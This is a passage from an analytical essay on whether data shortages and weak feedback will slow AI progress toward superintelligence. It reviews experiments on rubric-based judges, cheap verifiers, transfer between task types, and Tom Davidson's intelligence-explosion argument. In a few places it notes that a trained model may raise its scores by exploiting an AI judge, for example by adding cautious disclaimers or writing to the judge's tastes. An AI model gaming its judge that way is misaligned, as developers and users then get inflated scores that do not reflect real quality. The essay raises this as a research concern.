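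This is good evidence that a model can learn a demanding skill from a judge that is itself a trained model. It also shows that a limited amount of human judgement can support a lot of training, since experts scored a sample of proofs at the start and did no labelling in the final rounds. But proofs are unusually easy to judge, because everything needed to assess one is on the page and experts nearly always agree on whether a step follows. Neither is true of a plan to merge two companies. The experiment did without a mechanical check, but it still depended on an agreed standard and on results that a judge could assess straight away.

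### Two experiments with rubrics

Experiments with rubrics cover subjects further from mathematics. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions. Larger OpenAI models wrote a rubric for each question using a reference answer. A smaller one, GPT-4o-mini, scored 16 attempts at each question, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, used those scores to update Qwen.

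The main comparison was with training where the same judge just rated each answer from 1 to 10. The best rubric method beat this by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26 points would count as 30%. In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than adding up fixed weights.

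GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain could come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on the science test is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key.

Another experiment on HealthBench compared several kinds of feedback. The models were trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
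|---|---|
| Copying expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model that copied expert answers did worst. This matters for Reed's claim that AI companies lack records of people doing the work, because here a model learned more from having its own attempts judged than from imitating good examples. Rubrics written by an AI were about as good as those written by people when the AI had a reference answer to work from. Without one, the score fell by nearly four points but was still well above the score with the plain rating. Good answers to typical questions are therefore still valuable data, and some fields have few of them written down.

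Motwani and colleagues, at Oxford and Microsoft, studied how far a model could improve without a stronger model to judge it. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the same model as judge. This can work only if judging a story is easier than writing one, so they first tested that by having the model write several stories and pick the best. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to the model's ordinary output, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

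In training, the judge compared the model's attempts two at a time instead of giving each a mark. With eight stories, one that beat five of the other seven on a criterion such as plot would score 5/7 on it. The researchers also added a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion carried half the weight and the earlier ones shared the rest. They chose this interval because overall story quality began to fall after about 100 steps on a single criterion, even though the score for that criterion kept rising.

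GPT-5.2 preferred the new model's stories to the original model's 73.9% of the time. For a model trained with a fixed rubric, following Gunjal and colleagues, the figure was 57.5%. Three professional annotators each made 500 comparisons between the new model and the original and preferred the new one 70.5% of the time, so people saw the improvement too. But they didn't compare the new model with the fixed-rubric one, and the evidence that it is better than that model comes only from AI judges.

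Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of pairwise comparisons, but when it scored stories against a rubric, the average fell from 40.8 to 40.0.

The same method raised Qwen3-4B's HealthBench score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for the fixed rubric. The researchers had drawn up the 13 training criteria from the rubrics that HealthBench uses for grading, so the model practised on something close to the test's own marking scheme. This overlap doesn't explain why their method beat the others they tried, since a version with a separate rubric for each question gained slightly less, at 13.5%. But somebody training a model to run a company would have no such marking scheme to draw on.

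Before training on its own judgements, Qwen3-4B beat the 14-billion-parameter version of the same model in 1.8% of comparisons. Afterwards it won 27.9%, a big improvement, but the larger model still won most of the time without any of this training. The experiment shows a weak model catching up with stronger ones, but does not show that a leading model could pass the best human writers.

### Cheap judges and bad judges

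If training needed the best judge available, grading costs could slow AI progress. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) compared judges for tasks in medicine, law and finance. They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters and had three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, grade the results.

Training with one inexpensive open model, Gemma 4 26B, as the judge produced on average 95% of the improvement achieved with the best training judge in each comparison. Grading a thousand medical tasks with Gemma cost 45 cents, while Opus 4.6 cost $133.20 under the more thorough procedure used for the final grading. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing the results, which somewhat inflates its score. They also never trained a model with the three expensive judges, so they don't know how much better a model trained with Opus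 would have been.

After setting tasks aside for testing, Plesner and colleagues had only 225 legal tasks and 269 financial ones to train on, each with a rubric. Sets this small fit Toner's guess about how few examples a field might need, at least for written answers to legal and financial questions. They give little indication of how many examples it would take to train a model to handle a client from the first meeting to the final judgment.

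Training on verdicts from LFM2 24B, a model that agreed poorly with the expensive judges, left the smallest trainee (1.7 billion parameters) well below its starting score. But agreement with the expensive judges didn't guarantee improvement. Qwen3 8B agreed with them fairly well (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), yet a model of its own type also finished below its starting score after training on its verdicts. Motwani and colleagues had success with a model that judged itself, but they used comparisons instead of marks and kept changing the criteria, so the training method seems to matter as well as the quality of the judge.

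Together these experiments make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning works only where a program can check the answer. They leave more doubt about the step to superintelligence, because the rubric experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters. Those models are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and a stronger model may find faults in a judge that a weaker one misses. Encouragingly, Motwani and colleagues found that their method helped larger models more, but they tested it only up to 14 billion parameters.

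AI judges also did most of the grading. In the study by Plesner and colleagues, two human experts checked 50 of Opus's medical verdicts and found no mistakes, but that is a small sample from one field. If the training judge and the final judges both favour, say, cautious disclaimers, a model can improve its score by adding them.

Finally, the tasks were short. A model wrote a story, an answer or a proof, and the judge could read all of it at once. But much of the work that a superintelligence would have to do better than people takes months.

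### Why code may lose its advantage on long tasks

Long tasks are hard to learn even in programming, the standard example of a checkable field. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, made this point in a 2025 discussion of the blog post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole can get. The post argued that AI would be much better at some parts of AI research than at others, and that the slow parts would hold back the rest. A follow-up by the same blogger, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, quotes Lifland's reply at length.

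Lifland expected AI's skills to be less uneven than predicted in the post. He agreed that AI might learn coding tasks that take people a few hours much more easily than tasks of similar length in fields where work is harder to check. But a coding project that takes people months may offer few intermediate results that a program can check, so the training signal may be no better than in other work. Long projects also tend to have vague goals. He therefore expected AI to automate coding not that long before "fuzzier" skills. He was less sure that the argument applied to mathematics.

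Suppose a project has 100 stages, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and one mistake is enough to fail the final test. The model will pass about 0.6% of the time. If it makes 16 attempts, there is a 91% chance that all of them fail, in which case it learns nothing under GRPO. So even a perfectly reliable final test could be almost useless for training, while an imperfect judge of each stage would give the model something to learn from on every attempt.

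Real software projects aren't quite this bad. Programmers test individual parts as they go, they can see whether the program runs, and a failed test often shows which stage needs fixing. Code therefore keeps some of its advantage on long projects. But no test in the first month can show whether the chosen design will still be easy to change in the sixth. Experienced engineers use their own judgement for that, much as a senior lawyer does when assessing a contract.

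Lifland's argument doesn't show that such judgements are good enough to train on. If they are, AI could learn to do long projects in other fields at about the same time as in programming, and the lack of automatic checks in those fields wouldn't add much delay. If they aren't, AI will struggle with long projects in programming too, which could delay the automation of AI research itself. The follow-up to the original post acknowledged that the issue was central, listing progress on "messy" tasks, whose results aren't easily checked, among the main points on which its disagreement with *AI 2027* depended.

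Motwani and colleagues have proposed a way to train models on long tasks using judges, but haven't tried it yet. A model learning to write research reports would first practise only finding sources, and a judge would compare the sources it found. The model would then practise summarising them, and finally writing the whole report. Each stage would add its own criteria to the earlier ones. This seems feasible for research reports, because a good judge can recognise a useful source. For a business strategy or a drug programme, judging early plans requires knowing which ones tend to succeed, and people have learned that mostly by seeing how earlier plans turned out.

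## The view that data shortages slow the climb without stopping it

In a September 2026 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson agrees with Reed that data will hold AI back, but argues that superintelligence is still likely to come soon after AI takes over AI research. Davidson is a senior research fellow at Forethought who has written a series of studies on whether AI could speed up its own development. He looked for data shortages that would stop this process from accelerating and found several that would slow it down, but he doubts that any would stop the acceleration.

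Davidson thinks data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, but would probably cause only minor delays in the explosion that follows. He guesses that AI would then learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year.

### How software could improve itself

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AIs do the research that improves AI software. Each improvement lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then look for the next improvement. Software here means both algorithms and training data, and it improves when developers can reach the same capability with less computing power. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives a rough guess that the computing power needed falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold.

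Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done doubles the efficiency of AI software, the returns are 1, and if it quadruples the efficiency, they are 2. With returns of 2, each doubling of total research takes twice as much work as the last, but the same chips now run four times as many AI researchers, so it takes half the time. With returns of 1, the number of researchers only doubles, so the pace stays the same. With returns of 0.5, the number of researchers grows by only about 40%, so each doubling takes about 40% longer than the last. This ignores the computing power that experiments need and the duplication that occurs when many researchers work at once. Published estimates of the returns fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI.

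This loop doesn't require more data each time round. AI has so far improved with rapidly growing training sets, but Davidson points out that software progress means getting the same result from fewer inputs, and that researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. Training sets couldn't grow by orders of magnitude during a software explosion anyway, because the supply of computing power would stay roughly constant, but the explosion would need better data.

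The past rate of progress may therefore be a poor guide. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, even though their designs aren't very different. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain came from better data, including data generated by other models. Some came from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the computing power.

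Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing skill, but it doesn't produce a model more capable than the best one available. A forecast that extends the whole past trend beyond human level may count gains that came from copying stronger models and hiring human experts. Those methods wouldn't help an AI that had already surpassed every other model and every human expert. Nobody knows how much of the trend came from these sources. Some estimates that try to leave out distilled models and AI-written data still show very fast progress.

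### Running out of text

AI has to match human AI researchers before an intelligence explosion can start, and people have long expected a shortage of text to hinder this. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Villalobos and colleagues that developers would run out of suitable text within the current decade. That date hasn't passed, and models' demand for text is still growing faster than the supply of useful new text, as the estimate assumed.

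Davidson believes that the shortage of high-quality text already reduces the gains from training bigger models, and that AI would have improved faster in 2025 with more such text. But developers turned to reinforcement learning, and the overall pace of progress kept up. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use AI-generated tasks and carefully selected data, have started to use as much computing power as the initial training on text, or more. It was reasonable to forecast that text would run short, but so far that forecast has been a poor guide to overall AI progress.

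Developers can also train models on text that AI has written. The best-known objection is *model collapse*. Genewein and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) in which models trained repeatedly on their own output stopped improving and could even get worse. To see how this might happen, suppose one document in a hundred mentions a rare disease, and a model writes a hundred new documents, each with the same 1% chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, and a successor trained only on those documents would never learn that the disease exists. Each generation can lose a little more information this way.

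But developers can filter what a model writes before training on it. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers right, and a checker passes 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Of the answers that pass, 83% are right. With a poor checker that passes 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, only 27% of the answers that pass are right. That is still better than 20%, but most of the next model's training data would be wrong.

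This fits the results so far. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that AI-made data has worked fairly well in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate many problems and keep the ones that pass a check. Genewein and colleagues cite several methods that succeed by selecting or improving what a model writes. But Davidson notes that training purely on AI-made data often works less well than including some human data. Model collapse is therefore a good reason not to train a model on its own unfiltered output, but weak evidence that AI-made data will fail in general.

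Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, go further and argue that the shortage is of outside evidence that what models write is true. Text itself was never scarce, they say, and models can write as much of it as anyone wants. They work at Alibaba and recommend commercial supply platforms as a source of such evidence, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But the arithmetic of filtering supports the general point, since the amount of usable AI-made data depends on how good the checker or judge is.

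### Getting as far as automated research

More text wouldn't supply everything an AI researcher has to know. Davidson says there is plenty of code to learn from but much less data that demonstrates good research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task also still seems to improve performance on other kinds fairly little. If that continues, companies may have to create training data for most parts of AI research, either by recording researchers' screens or by constructing practice tasks for each part.

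This is close to Reed's position. He told Transformer that data will slow an intelligence explosion because AI needs data to master research. On this account, AI research is a collection of many skills that people learn on the job, from designing experiments to running large computing clusters. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for several leading AI developers, described a similar limit. To design its tasks, his company needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and only a limited number are available to hire.

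AI companies have a lot of money to spend on the problem. Besides buying data, they use around 20% of their computing power to generate it, according to guesses reported by Transformer. Davidson told the site, "The market economy will find a way." He may be right, but he says this phase wasn't his focus, and he doesn't estimate how long the delay would last. His claim that data shortages would have only a minor effect applies after AI has matched human researchers, while much of Reed's argument is about how AI reaches that point.

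### Above the human-quality ceiling

Davidson starts the explosion at AI-human parity, when a company would make about as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Because AIs and humans would have different strengths, he guesses that together they might supply ten times as much thinking as the humans alone. If thinking accounts for half of software progress and computing power for the other half, software would improve about three times as fast (the square root of ten), and AI overall about twice as fast.

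He doesn't expect large data shortages at this stage, because the AIs would be practising the same work the company wants them to do. When an AI designed a bad experiment, the company could study the mistake and produce a test, rubric or demonstration to correct it. Human experts could help with this until fairly late in the explosion.

However, the company would run into what Davidson calls the *human-quality ceiling*, roughly the best data that is easy to get from human experts or from things that people have built. Developers have been moving towards it. OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training material, and other companies turn complex software into exercises in which an AI has to rebuild it. Both methods rely on skills that people already have, and a company could not hire anyone to give demonstrations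 better than the best experts can.

AI would have to produce the training examples that are beyond human ability. Davidson argues that an AI could think about a problem for a long time and pass its best answer to a successor, which would learn to reach that answer quickly. He also argues that people can often set a hard problem and check the answer without being able to solve it, and that experts already build training environments in which models produce solutions beyond human ability. He therefore expects data to keep improving beyond human level, though the extra thinking would use more scarce computing power.

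Some evidence suggests that the slowdown isn't very large. In many fields, developers' data has been getting close to the ceiling for some time, and Davidson thinks it's plausible that software progress in those fields hasn't slowed. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in the computing power used to train them, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But developers were still hiring experts throughout that period. The record shows that developers can do well near the ceiling, which is only indirect evidence about what happens above it.

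### The paradigm tax

The other thing that slows progress is how today's models learn about AI. They learned about the transformer, the network design behind current language models, from the millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that people have written. When an AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written anything about it. An AI that matches human researchers on familiar techniques could therefore fall behind them again on its own inventions. Davidson calls this the *paradigm tax*.

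A human researcher could learn a new technique from one good paper, but the AI might not, because current models need far more examples than people do. The AI would then have to write a large and varied set of explanations, worked examples and programs, and train its successor on them. Its developer could also make models better at learning from a few examples, or avoid promising techniques that are hard for models to learn, though avoiding them would also slow progress by leaving fewer ideas to explore.

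In the summary of his paper, Davidson treats this tax as recurring with every new paradigm, at about the same size each time. Later in the paper, he describes it as a one-off, because the problem disappears once AI can learn new ideas without a large human literature. The one-off version supports his conclusion better. It's also plausible in the long run, because an AI could eventually read everything about a new technique and practise it across thousands of copies at once, which no human can do.

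It is harder to say whether AI can get that far. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that an explosion may be difficult or impossible until AI learns about as efficiently as people do, because research taste has to keep up as the field changes. Reed similarly told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be weakest at inventing new paradigms. If they are right, the tax could stop the explosion from starting. Davidson replies that AIs at parity would make up for this weakness with speed, numbers and constant testing, while people continued to do the parts with little data. This seems reasonable for modest improvements on existing methods, but more doubtful for a completely new approach, where people would also have little experience.

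### Does the explosion still accelerate?

Davidson mainly argues that neither problem stops the explosion from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by about the same proportion. In his example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make everything take 50% longer, the two steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second is still much faster.

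The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on the handicap staying constant. Suppose that without data problems, three equal steps of progress would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each step would take if data problems made the first step 50% longer and affected later steps in different ways.

| Step | No handicap | Handicap stays at 1.5 | Handicap grows by a fifth per step | Handicap grows by half per step |
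|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 14.4 | 18 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 8 | 11.5 | 18 |

In the last column the handicap grows by half at each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to 3.375, which exactly cancels the acceleration. If it grew any faster, each step would take longer than the last. So Davidson doesn't need a constant handicap, just one that, in this example, grows by less than half at each step.

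He expects a constant handicap because no step can draw on human data once AI is above the ceiling. The lack of it makes each step harder, but doesn't affect later steps more than earlier ones. This is a good answer to the claim that losing human data must have an ever-growing effect. But it only shows that the same resource is missing each time, and replacing it could still become harder or easier from one step to the next.

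There are reasons to expect the handicap to grow. Human writing about today's methods would still give an AI some help with the first new technique, but less with the fifth. Human experts could check the early work but probably not the later work. The handicap from losing human writing could level off once none of that writing is useful. Checking is more worrying, because telling good work from bad could keep getting harder as the work gets more advanced.

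Data shortages may also slow progress less over time, because each generation of AI should be better than the last at making training data and learning from it. Davidson describes a model in which passing the ceiling makes acceleration stronger. In this model, data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, so the past trend already includes a small slowdown each year, and those slowdowns would end once AI passed the ceiling. He finds this less likely because extracting skill from people seems to him quite different from creating it from scratch.

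A constant handicap is therefore a reasonable middle guess, but Davidson's argument doesn't establish it. The most important unknown is whether AIs improve as fast at judging advanced work as at producing it.

A fixed delay in months has a different effect from a fixed percentage delay. If every step needs an extra six months to produce data, the steps in the example take 18, 14 and 11.3 months. They keep getting shorter but can never take less than six months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time to complete each round of the feedback loop shrinks towards zero. With a fixed loop time, progress could still be faster than exponential, since each round might bring a bigger improvement than the last. Any data that takes a fixed time to collect would set a minimum loop time.

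### How long the delay might be

Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement rather than a calculation, and it's more fragile than his claim about acceleration. In the table's fourth column, where the handicap grows by a fifth per step, each step is still faster than the last, but the six steps together take just over twice as long as they would without the handicap. So progress could accelerate, as he predicts, and still take longer than he expects.

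The models behind such forecasts are also rough. A reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses from five laboratory employees. A forecast that an explosion would compress several years of progress into one could easily be wrong by more than a factor of two, even without accounting for the effect of data.

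Davidson thinks a limit on computing power could very plausibly block the explosion altogether. Some improvements work much better in large training runs. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If past progress depended on ever-larger runs, progress will slow when computing power stops growing. Davidson suggests that this might halve the returns to research. With returns of 1.5, each doubling of research takes about 30% less time than the last, but at the halved value of 0.75 it takes about 19% longer, so there is no explosion.

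Epoch AI suggests that if better data drove most past progress, limits on computing power may matter less, and an explosion might come just from building better training environments. But then progress would depend more heavily on data that people helped to make, and the human-quality ceiling would matter more. Forecasters who cite better data as a way around the shortage of computing power therefore can't treat its supply as a minor issue. The Epoch AI author leans against an explosion, mainly because of computing power, but doesn't rule it out.

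### Data among DeepMind's seven bottlenecks

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about data in a different way. They list seven possible obstacles between AGI and superintelligence, along with what might overcome each one.

| Bottleneck | What might go wrong | What might counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Good data stops growing fast enough | AI-made data, simulation, more efficient learning |
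| Economic and natural resources | Money, chips or energy run short | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency, new infrastructure |
| Neural paradigm | Large neural networks turn out not to be enough | Further research, with help from AI |
| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort | More capable and more numerous AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | AI can't form concepts that people don't already have | Many AIs working together, learning by interaction |
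| Evaluation problem | Nobody can measure general ability above human level well enough to train on it | AI help with building tests and giving feedback |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents, misuse or public opposition lead to limits | Economic pressure and international competition |

They say the data wall may be a "friction but not a fundamental blocker". If AI gets from AGI to superintelligence through more computing power, they reason, the same computing power can also generate more data, run more simulations and let AIs collect more experience. They leave the size of each obstacle as an open research question.

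It also concerns the supply of data more than the quality of feedback, and they are less reassuring about feedback. They consider the evaluation problem currently unsolved and one of the most plausible practical barriers to AI improving itself. They warn that self-improvement could stall or degenerate unless feedback grows as quickly as the AI's abilities. In Davidson's terms, this would be a handicap that grows with each step. AI companies could have all the data they wanted and still be unable to tell which of two superhuman research plans was better.

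The abstraction barrier raises a related doubt: if today's models are limited by present-day concepts, making more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The thought experiment isn't conclusive, since no human went straight from pre-Newtonian science to relativity either. People invented the missing concepts over centuries by testing ideas against the world, and an AI that could run experiments might do the same.

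### From AI research to other work

Even if the explosion produces an AI that is brilliant at AI research, that AI would still lack data on most other jobs, and Reed thinks it would have to learn them slowly. Davidson replies that Reed's side confuses a trained network with the algorithm that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both games. Developers built the transformer to process text and later used it for images, sound and controlling robots. A physicist can't practise medicine without training, but the brain that learned physics could have learned medicine.

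On this view, the intelligence explosion has to produce one very good learner that can then pick up each job from about as many examples as a person needs. Davidson sees four ways to build such a learner: better training algorithms, better learning from material in the model's working memory, AI-made practice data based on a few real examples, and entirely new methods. He is unsure whether training from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning, but he expects some combination of these to succeed.

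He also suggests that a company could check this by developing a learning method on mathematics and coding, then testing how quickly it learns an online game, specialist accounting software or an old government computer system. If the method did well on such different tasks, it would probably do well on real jobs too. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah without any such test, yet it turned out to work for algebra.

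This answers one of Reed's main objections, because it doesn't require AI companies to have data on every job before the explosion. They need enough variety to tell a good learning method from a bad one, and computers already offer a lot of it.

But some of Davidson's examples show only that a learning method can work in a new field, not that it can learn one from very little data. The transformer works on images and sound when developers train it on enormous amounts of both. Chess and Go both have exact rules and a clear winner, and AlphaZero's algorithm needed huge numbers of practice games to master each. Human beings are the only example of a learner that is efficient across nearly everything. They also developed in the physical and social world and later applied their abilities to abstract problems, whereas Davidson's AI would have to start with abstract problems and move to the physical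 and social world.

So there's good reason to think a powerful learning method would carry over to other fields, but less reason to think it would need only a few examples there. Davidson's proposed tests could largely settle both questions for work done on a computer, well before anyone relied on the method elsewhere. For work that depends on physical skill, or on how customers and rivals respond over months, the company would still need some real-world experience. Davidson thinks it could gather enough within months if employers and workers cooperated.

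## Do skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks?

Reed's argument holds only if there is little *transfer*, meaning improvement on kinds of tasks that a model didn't train on. If transfer is strong, AI companies can keep training models on tasks they can score easily, and it hardly matters that they lack records of other work. If transfer is weak, progress towards superintelligence depends on how quickly companies can supply scores for one field after another, unless automated research produces a better learning method, as Davidson expects.

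Skills can also carry over from judged tasks to checkable ones. If training on conversations scored by judges improves a model's mathematics, relying on judges is less of a disadvantage for developers than the usual emphasis on checkable tasks suggests.

### Changing the practice and the scores separately

Training with a verifier usually means training on mathematics, and training with a reward model usually means training on conversation, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the practice material or the scoring made the difference. Yin and colleagues separated the effects of material and scoring. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model that had learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts each.

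The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions with known answers in many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or ordinary chat requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong. Either a verifier scored each response by comparing its final answer with the known one, or a reward model scored it without access to the known answer. Only the reward model could score responses to the chat requests, because those requests had no known answers.

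MATH500 tests mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, an AI judge compares the model's answers to open-ended requests with those of an older GPT-4 model. The score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

| Practice and score | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
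| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, although the training included no conversations. Some skill therefore carried over from checkable tasks, but the gains levelled off early. The win rate reached 27.2% after five passes through the problems and rose less than three points in the next ten, while the chat-trained model went from 42.4% to 61.2% over those ten passes. More checkable data doesn't seem to help much either. General-Reasoner-4B, a model of the same size that another team had trained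 on 46 times as many checkable questions, reached 30.3%.

More surprisingly, the chat-trained model almost matched the model trained on mathematics with a verifier, scoring 79.2 against 79.8 in mathematics, although only about 4% of its own prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Its reasoning mistakes fell from 26.6% of the MATH500 problems to 20.0%, while answers marked wrong only because of their format were rare before and after training, so the gain wasn't just better formatting. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may itself have learned something about correctness.

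It is unclear whether training with a verifier works better for the hardest problems. On the AIME, a difficult competition for school students, the model trained with a verifier scored 14.3% and the chat-trained one 11.7%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the chat-trained version scored higher, 15.7% to 13.5%. The test had only 90 problems, so neither gap is strong evidence.

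For conversation, the practice material mattered more than the scoring. Scoring the same mathematics problems with the reward model instead of the verifier added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and replacing the mathematics with chat while keeping the reward model added another 26.9. Reed would expect this, since he thinks models get good at what they practise. The result gives less support to his claim that the practice must be slow to arrange, because the chat training used 5,000 prompts and took a little over three hours on eight graphics processors. However, it relied on a reward model that others had already trained on a large collection of preferences.

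Developers can combine the two kinds of training. A model trained first on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than with either kind of training alone. Its AlpacaEval win rate was only 48.8%, so the combination still involved a tradeoff.

### How much of this was learning to answer the question

How much conversation improves depends heavily on the starting model. About a quarter of Qwen3-4B-Base's answers on Arena-Hard ran on until they hit the length limit, but only 3% did after training on mathematics. Part of the improvement was therefore probably that the model learned to answer the question and stop.

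Yin and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval win rate only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while training on chat with the reward model raised it to 35.1%. The Llama model also gained less in mathematics (43.6 to 46.8 on MATH500), so it had less improvement to carry over to chat. Still, the leading AI models can already hold a conversation, so in that respect the Llama result is the better guide to them.

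No person graded the conversations, so the chat-trained model's lead may come partly from the reward model and the AI judge favoring the same kinds of answers. The chat-trained model also ranked first under a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its AlpacaEval lead over the mathematics-trained model fell from 31 points to 13. It still led by 14 points on an Arena-Hard score that adjusts for length and formatting, so longer answers and heavier formatting don't explain the lead.

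All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they answered each prompt in a single response, without tools or extended reasoning. The experiment therefore can't show whether skill at month-long coding projects would help with month-long business projects.

### Two studies that point in different directions

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry the gains over to other fields. The training method best predicted whether gains carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning generally improved in other fields, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse.

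To check this, the researchers trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. Two imitated a larger model's correct solutions, and the third learned by reinforcement, receiving a reward for each correct final answer. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 27.7 to 53.8, and the better imitating copy reached 49.8. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage or following instructions, reinforcement learning raised the average from 45.7 to 53.2, while both imitating copies fell below 30.

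The researchers also found that reinforcement mainly changed the likelihood of words that organise an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation changed the likelihood of many words unrelated to the task. This somewhat supports Toner's impression that reasoning models had picked up a general habit of noticing mistakes and going back.

The average makes the gain outside reasoning look broader than it is. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain in other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics, which gives 29% for these four tests. However, the score on one test, CoQA, almost tripled from a very low 10.0 to 28.2. Without CoQA, the figure would be about 5%. Instruction following, which is closer to an assistant's usual work, rose only from 69.2 to 70.0. A program can mark the answers to all four tests, so this is transfer from one kind of checkable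 task to another.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It used 16 tests to compare 18 open models with the versions they were trained from. The models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

The same researchers then trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Training on mathematics also improved the model's code, but training on either mathematics or code made it worse at the law, finance and medicine tests. The gap between the trained field and the others widened during training, then levelled off. Hu and colleagues conclude that skills carry over between fields that call for similar reasoning, and that mathematics and code have a fixed logical structure that legal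 and medical questions lack.

Some of the individual results are hard to interpret. Developers had trained two models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, by the same method, but outside their own field the smaller model's score fell 23 points and the larger model's rose 24. A finance model's score on PubMedQA, a medical test, fell from 3.3% to 1.3%. Its answers are yes, no or maybe, so guessing would get about a third right. Scores that low suggest the models often failed to answer in the expected form. This makes the averages across the 18 models rather unreliable. The single-field training runs are better evidence because the three copies differed only in their practice problems.

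These studies may disagree largely because they started with different kinds of models. Huan and colleagues, and Yin and colleagues in their main experiment, used raw models, which had only learned to continue text. Hu and colleagues started with models that could already follow basic instructions, and found little transfer to other kinds of work. The Llama result fits this pattern. If the pattern holds, training on checkable tasks gives a raw model a large, one-time general improvement, and later improvement in law or conversation has to come from practice in those areas. None of the studies tested this directly, and all used models far smaller than the leading ones.

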